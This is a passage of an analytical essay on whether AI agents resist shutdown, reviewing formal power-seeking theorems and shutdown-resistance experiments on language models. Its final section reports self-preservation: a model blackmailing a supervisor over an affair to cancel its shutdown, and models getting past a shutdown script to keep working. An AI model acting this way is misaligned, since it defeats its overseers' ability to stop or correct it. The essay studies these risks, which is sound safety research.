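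This is plausible for a person whose upbringing went well, but we don't know whether a machine's training has gone well. Thorstad accepts that training can fail, and mentions an agent that learned to open chests with keys and then, where keys were plentiful, collected keys and ignored the chests. He argues that such failures often involve very simple systems and fall far short of what a catastrophe would require. He also reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give everyone tumors to speed up cancer research. But a model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do, and nobody in this dispute has measured r.

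### When nobody knows the agent's goal

Tarsney (2025) gives a more general defense of convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. His agents face a finite series of choices and maximize the expected utility of the final outcome, so his results don't depend on discounted rewards. To represent ignorance of an agent's goal, he draws its utility function at random from a distribution that treats all outcomes alike, leaves no utility function out, and gives zero probability to an agent indifferent to everything.

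Tarsney measures power by the lotteries over outcomes that an agent can bring about. If one position offers every lottery that another offers, and more, a random agent is more likely to choose it. If the smaller set of lotteries lies strictly inside the larger one, so that the agent can improve on any lottery from the smaller set in every direction, a random agent chooses the larger set with probability 1. If the larger set contains only a permuted copy of the smaller one, a random agent is at least as likely to choose the larger set, and strictly more likely if the copy lies strictly inside it.

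He applies this to survival. A destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could have had the same lottery by surviving and doing nothing. So a surviving agent has every option that a destroyed one has, and usually more.

For example, suppose the robot's goal depends only on what happens to a parcel. If the robot is off, the parcel has a 50% chance of arriving early, a 30% chance of arriving late, and a 20% chance of getting lost. If the robot stays on, it can move ten percentage points from any of these outcomes to any other. Staying on is then better for every goal that isn't indifferent between the three outcomes, including the goal of losing the parcel. This is much stronger than a two-to-one majority, because no goal about the parcel favors shutdown.

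The argument assumes that a surviving agent could get the same lottery by doing nothing, which Tarsney acknowledges is a slight idealization. It fails if the technician would replace a switched-off robot with a better one that delivers early 90% of the time. The old robot can achieve at most 60% by staying on, so it now favors shutdown if it wants the parcel to arrive early, though it still favors staying on if it wants the parcel lost. This exception matters because people often switch a system off to replace it with a better one.

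Tarsney also proves that no measure of power can rank every pair of positions and still predict what random agents will choose. Suppose there are three outcomes. In one position, the agent can veto an outcome, which leaves the other two at 50% each. In the other, it can boost an outcome to 60%, which leaves the other two at 20% each. An agent that is happy with two outcomes (utilities of 1, 1 and 0) gets an expected utility of 1 from the veto and 0.8 from the boost. An agent that wants only one (utilities of 1, 0 and 0) gets 0.5 from the veto and 0.6 from the boost. To predict which position a random agent will choose, we need to know how common each of these patterns of utilities is.

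Tarsney therefore expects convergence to be most predictive for agents with a good chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near-certainty. An agent with almost any goal would prefer such power to almost any alternative. In a world with many powerful agents, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options, convergence might predict relatively little. Tarsney does not claim that the goals of real AI systems are random or close to it.

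He also considers agents that are averse to power-seeking in itself. If we know nothing about an agent's goals, it is no more likely to be averse to power than attracted to it, so on balance such agents might still choose the more powerful position more often. But when designers penalize power, we do know something about the agent's goals, provided that it ends up with the aversion they intended.

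### Goals that fit the training

Krakovna and Kramar respond to the worry about random goals by considering only goals consistent with training. Their training-compatible goal set contains every reward function for which the trained agent's action is best in every state it visited during training. In the video game CoinRun, for instance, researchers trained an agent to reach a coin that was always at the end of the level. Reaching the coin and reaching the end are both compatible with that training. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

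Suppose the trained agent faces a new situation in which one action leads to a terminal off state and the others keep it running. In training, the agent never visited any of the states it can now reach, including the off state, so swapping these states' rewards turns one compatible goal into another. By the earlier swapping argument, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals, where n is the number of states it could keep revisiting. In Krakovna and Kramar's model, the agent collects the off state's reward only once, so a state counts toward n if its discounted number of visits can exceed 1.

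How patient the agent must be depends on how quickly it can return to a state. If it needs ten steps to reach a state and ten more for each return, the state counts toward n once γ is above about 0.93.

Collecting the off reward only once makes shutdown much less attractive than in the earlier examples. If we draw the delivery robot's rewards uniformly between 0 and 1 and set γ to 0.9, the theorem guarantees that the robot stays on under at least two thirds of goals. The exact figure is 99.6%, because a room with a reward of 0.1 at every step is worth as much as an off state with a single reward of 1. When the robot collects the off reward at every step, it chooses shutdown under roughly a third of goals.

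Krakovna and Kramar list the assumptions they would like others to examine or relax. The agent learns a goal, and training picks that goal at random from the compatible set. There are finitely many states and actions, and no reward is negative. The agent is patient, and from the new situation it can't reach any state it visited in training.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem*, also by Thorstad, rejects Krakovna and Kramar's assumption that a trained agent's goal is chosen at random from the compatible goals. Someone who has learned not to steal won't steal an unattended albino snake, even if she has never seen one before. Under the assumption, however, each compatible goal that favors walking away is paired with an equally likely one that favors stealing the snake. Thorstad argues that today's leading models don't learn this way, because they pick up general features of situations and apply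 them to new cases.

Suppose the delivery robot has let technicians switch it off in ten doorways and now meets a technician in an eleventh. Its behavior in the first ten is good evidence of what it will do in the eleventh if its goal has a single weight for letting technicians do what they want, but no evidence if its goal gives every state a separate reward. Thorstad is right that the single-weight description is closer to how current models learn.

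But the general feature an agent learns can be the wrong one. The CoinRun agent had learned to go to the end of the level, and it did so reliably in new levels. Thorstad's objection therefore undermines the figure of n/(n + 1), but it doesn't show that an agent that accepts shutdown in training will accept it elsewhere. He supports proposals to include many shutdown requests in training.

The same paper discusses a 2024 theorem by Elliott Thornley. If an agent prefers what would happen if its shutdown button stayed unpressed, and doesn't mind tampering with the button in itself, then under some further assumptions it will try to prevent anyone from pressing it. Thorstad replies that a request to shut down gives the agent information. A robot that sees the technician reach for the switch might infer that she has noticed some danger, and might then prefer to be off. This reply works only if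 the robot cares about the danger. It also doesn't apply to the power-seeking theorems, where an optimal agent acts as if it already knew how its environment works and what its goal is, so a request can't change its plan.

### Small changes after testing

Designers may know that an agent accepts shutdown in tests without knowing its goal. In *Quantifying Stability of Non-Power-Seeking in Artificial Agents*, Gunter, Liokumovich and Krakovna (2024) ask whether such an agent will still accept shutdown if its environment changes slightly. They consider agents that nearly maximize a known reward function and agents whose behavior is fixed.

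One theorem covers agents that nearly maximize a known reward function. It starts with a set of "safe" states that an agent can't leave, such as being off. An environment passes the theorem's test if every policy within ε of the optimal value reaches a safe state in at most N steps on average, wherever it starts. Any sufficiently similar environment then also passes, with N + 1 steps instead of N and a margin of ε/2 instead of ε. The similarity measure compares rewards, transition probabilities and everything that can happen afterward. The proof also requires that no other state in the new environment closely resemble a safe one.

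If there is such a state, the conclusion can fail after an arbitrarily small change. In a counterexample that Gunter and colleagues call "playing dead", every action that used to switch the agent off now puts it in a state like off, except that the agent has a tiny chance of escaping at each step. The agent stays there for a long time, but near-optimal policies never reach the real off state. The delivery robot would be playing dead if the technician's switch put it into a standby mode from which it occasionally woke up.

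We can try to apply the theorems to the penalized robot because Gunter and colleagues allow rewards to depend on actions. In the earlier example, driving away was worth 7.02 before the penalty of 7.84, so it scored 0.82 less than waiting for the technician. ε has to be smaller than 0.82, because with a larger ε the near-optimal policies would include driving away.

The larger problem is the condition that near-optimal policies must reach a safe state from every state. A robot that accepts shutdown in the doorway but keeps working when left alone in the workshop doesn't meet this condition, unless something eventually switches it off in the workshop too. Yet designers want AUP to produce robots that behave this way.

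In other ways the test is too easy to pass. An agent can resist shutdown for a while and still pass if it shuts down later. Gunter and colleagues also point out that adding a 1/N chance of shutdown to every step makes any environment pass, although nobody would consider that an adequate safety measure.

Their other result doesn't require a reward function. It applies to a fixed policy whose action probabilities change smoothly with its inputs, such as a language model that represents each input as a point in space. Gunter and colleagues prove that a small change in the environment can't make the probability of shutdown drop suddenly, although it can make it jump up. For small enough changes, the drop is at most the size of the change multiplied by

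(1/(1 − λ)) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × the number of safe states.

Here λ describes how slowly the agent leaves the states from which it could still shut down. If there is one off state and a tenth of the remaining runs end there at each step, λ is 0.9 and the multiplier is 110. A change of size 0.001 can then lower the probability of shutdown by at most 11 percentage points. If only a hundredth of the remaining runs end there at each step, the multiplier is 10,100, and the limit for the same change is above 100%, so it does not restrict how far the probability can fall.

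The measured size of a change also grows with the number of states, which is enormous for a language model. Gunter and colleagues acknowledge that their bounds may be too weak to be useful in practice. They also expect the problem to worsen as models become more capable, because a model that can better distinguish tests from real use will represent the two more differently.

### Does training pass on the penalty?

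The AUP agents that passed the off-switch test calculated the penalty each time they chose an action, so the penalty was part of their objective by design. A designer could instead use the penalized reward to train a neural network and then deploy the network without calculating the penalty again. The network's goal might then not include the penalty.

Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* argues that we shouldn't expect trained agents to adopt their reward as their goal. The essay is about policy-gradient methods, which adjust a network so that it is more likely to repeat actions that led to reward. In Turner's view, reward strengthens whatever computations produced the rewarded action. Suppose a person presses a button to reward an agent for putting trash in a can. The agent was probably processing information about the trash when it acted, not about the button, so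 it learns to put away trash and has no particular reason to seize the button.

Training does select for agents that get a lot of reward, but Turner argues that it selects equally strongly for everything that correlates with reward. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, training favors agents that seek red objects as much as it favors agents that seek reward.

The same reasoning applies to a penalty. Suppose the delivery robot trains only in doorways where a technician is about to switch it off, and the penalty makes it wait for her every time. Any of the goals below could explain why it waits, but they lead to different behavior in other situations.

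| What the robot may have learned to pursue | Technician at the doorway | Alone in the workshop with its own switch | Asked in the workshop to switch itself off |
|---|---|---|---|
| The task minus the penalty | Waits | Stays on | Stays on |
| Being off | Waits | Switches itself off | Switches itself off |
| Standing still near technicians | Waits | Unclear | Stands still |
| Doing what technicians want | Waits | Stays on | Switches itself off |

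The designer can't tell from training in doorways which of these the robot has learned. The robot that learned the penalty exactly isn't the best of the four, because it ignores the request.

Under Krakovna and Kramar's assumptions, penalizing the agent in training doesn't change their count. The agent never visits the new off state during training, so the penalty doesn't constrain that state's reward. The penalty can help only if training includes shutdown and the agent applies what it learned there to new situations.

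Turner allows for exceptions, such as some algorithms that store a value for every state. These are guaranteed to find a policy that maximizes reward, but only after far more exploration than an agent could do in the real world. The essay also doesn't analyze language models, which are trained on text about reward before reinforcement learning begins. They could therefore already have a tendency to seek reward, which reinforcement learning could strengthen.

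*When is reward ever the optimization target*, a forum question prompted by the essay, mentions the writer Gwern's counterargument that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms. Even a simple training method could produce a network that has learned to plan for reward. How often this happens is an empirical question, and it may differ between training methods.

Some evidence suggests that a training reward can change how agents behave around shutdown. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes work by Cullen and colleagues (2026), who trained agents to collect coins in small grids where pressing a button made the run last longer. Their reward function encouraged the agents to be neutral about the length of the run. The agents learned to choose almost evenly between shorter and longer runs, while collecting nearly as many coins as possible in the time they had.

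This shows that such training can work in small grids, but it doesn't show what goal the agents acquired. Thorstad objects that a neutral agent often passes up coins it could have collected by extending the run.

If Turner is right, some of the loopholes in AUP also become less worrying. An agent that searches for ways to lower its penalty might hand its work to a second robot, but a network that has only learned to wait for technicians has no penalty to lower. It could still have a reason to resist shutdown. Turner expects that an agent that wants to put away trash will avoid changes that would make it stop wanting to. This is the usual argument from instrumental convergence, applied to a learned goal.

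### Evidence from language models

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* reviews the main results from tests of how language models respond to being shut down. In a 2025 experiment by Lynch and colleagues, Claude 4 had access to fictional emails showing that a supervisor planned to shut it down at 5 p.m. and that he was having an affair. The model threatened to expose the affair unless he canceled the shutdown.

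The most comprehensive study that Thorstad found is by Schlatter and colleagues (2026). They gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown script. A model counted as resisting if it still managed to answer later problems. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted between 88% and 95% of the time.

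When the prompt told the models to comply with shutdown requests, resistance fell to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. When the prompt said that shutdown took priority over any other instruction, Grok 4 still resisted 2% of the time.

In a 2025 follow-up, Rajamanoharan and Nanda strengthened the request and told three leading models to comply by continuing to ask for the next problem. The models stopped resisting shutdown, even when told that it was meant to wipe them and replace them with a more capable system. A model that was trying to preserve itself should have resisted more after learning this. The result fits better with models that were trying to finish their task and were unsure which instruction took priority.

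Thorstad concludes that these studies are weak evidence about catastrophic situations. The math experiment involved no serious harm and only one kind of task, and he attributes most of the problem to Grok 4. That is fair for the prompts that told models to comply, but without that instruction, o3 and GPT-5 resisted about as often as Grok 4. All three models date from 2025, and more capable ones have since replaced them.

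The experiments show that language models can interfere with a shutdown when it conflicts with their task, much as Russell's coffee-fetching robot does. But they don't test the claim that most goals favor interfering. The theorems vary the rewards assigned to outcomes in a fixed environment, whereas Schlatter and colleagues kept the task the same and varied the instructions. The theorems also assume that the agent's goal is fixed. One added sentence took a model from resisting most of the time to never resisting, which is hard to reconcile with a fixed goal unless following instructions is part of that goal.

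A closer test would be to give a model many different goals by reassigning the same rewards among the same outcomes, including shutdown, and count how often it stays on. Repeating the test on a model trained with a penalty for power, in situations outside its training, would show whether the penalty changed that count.
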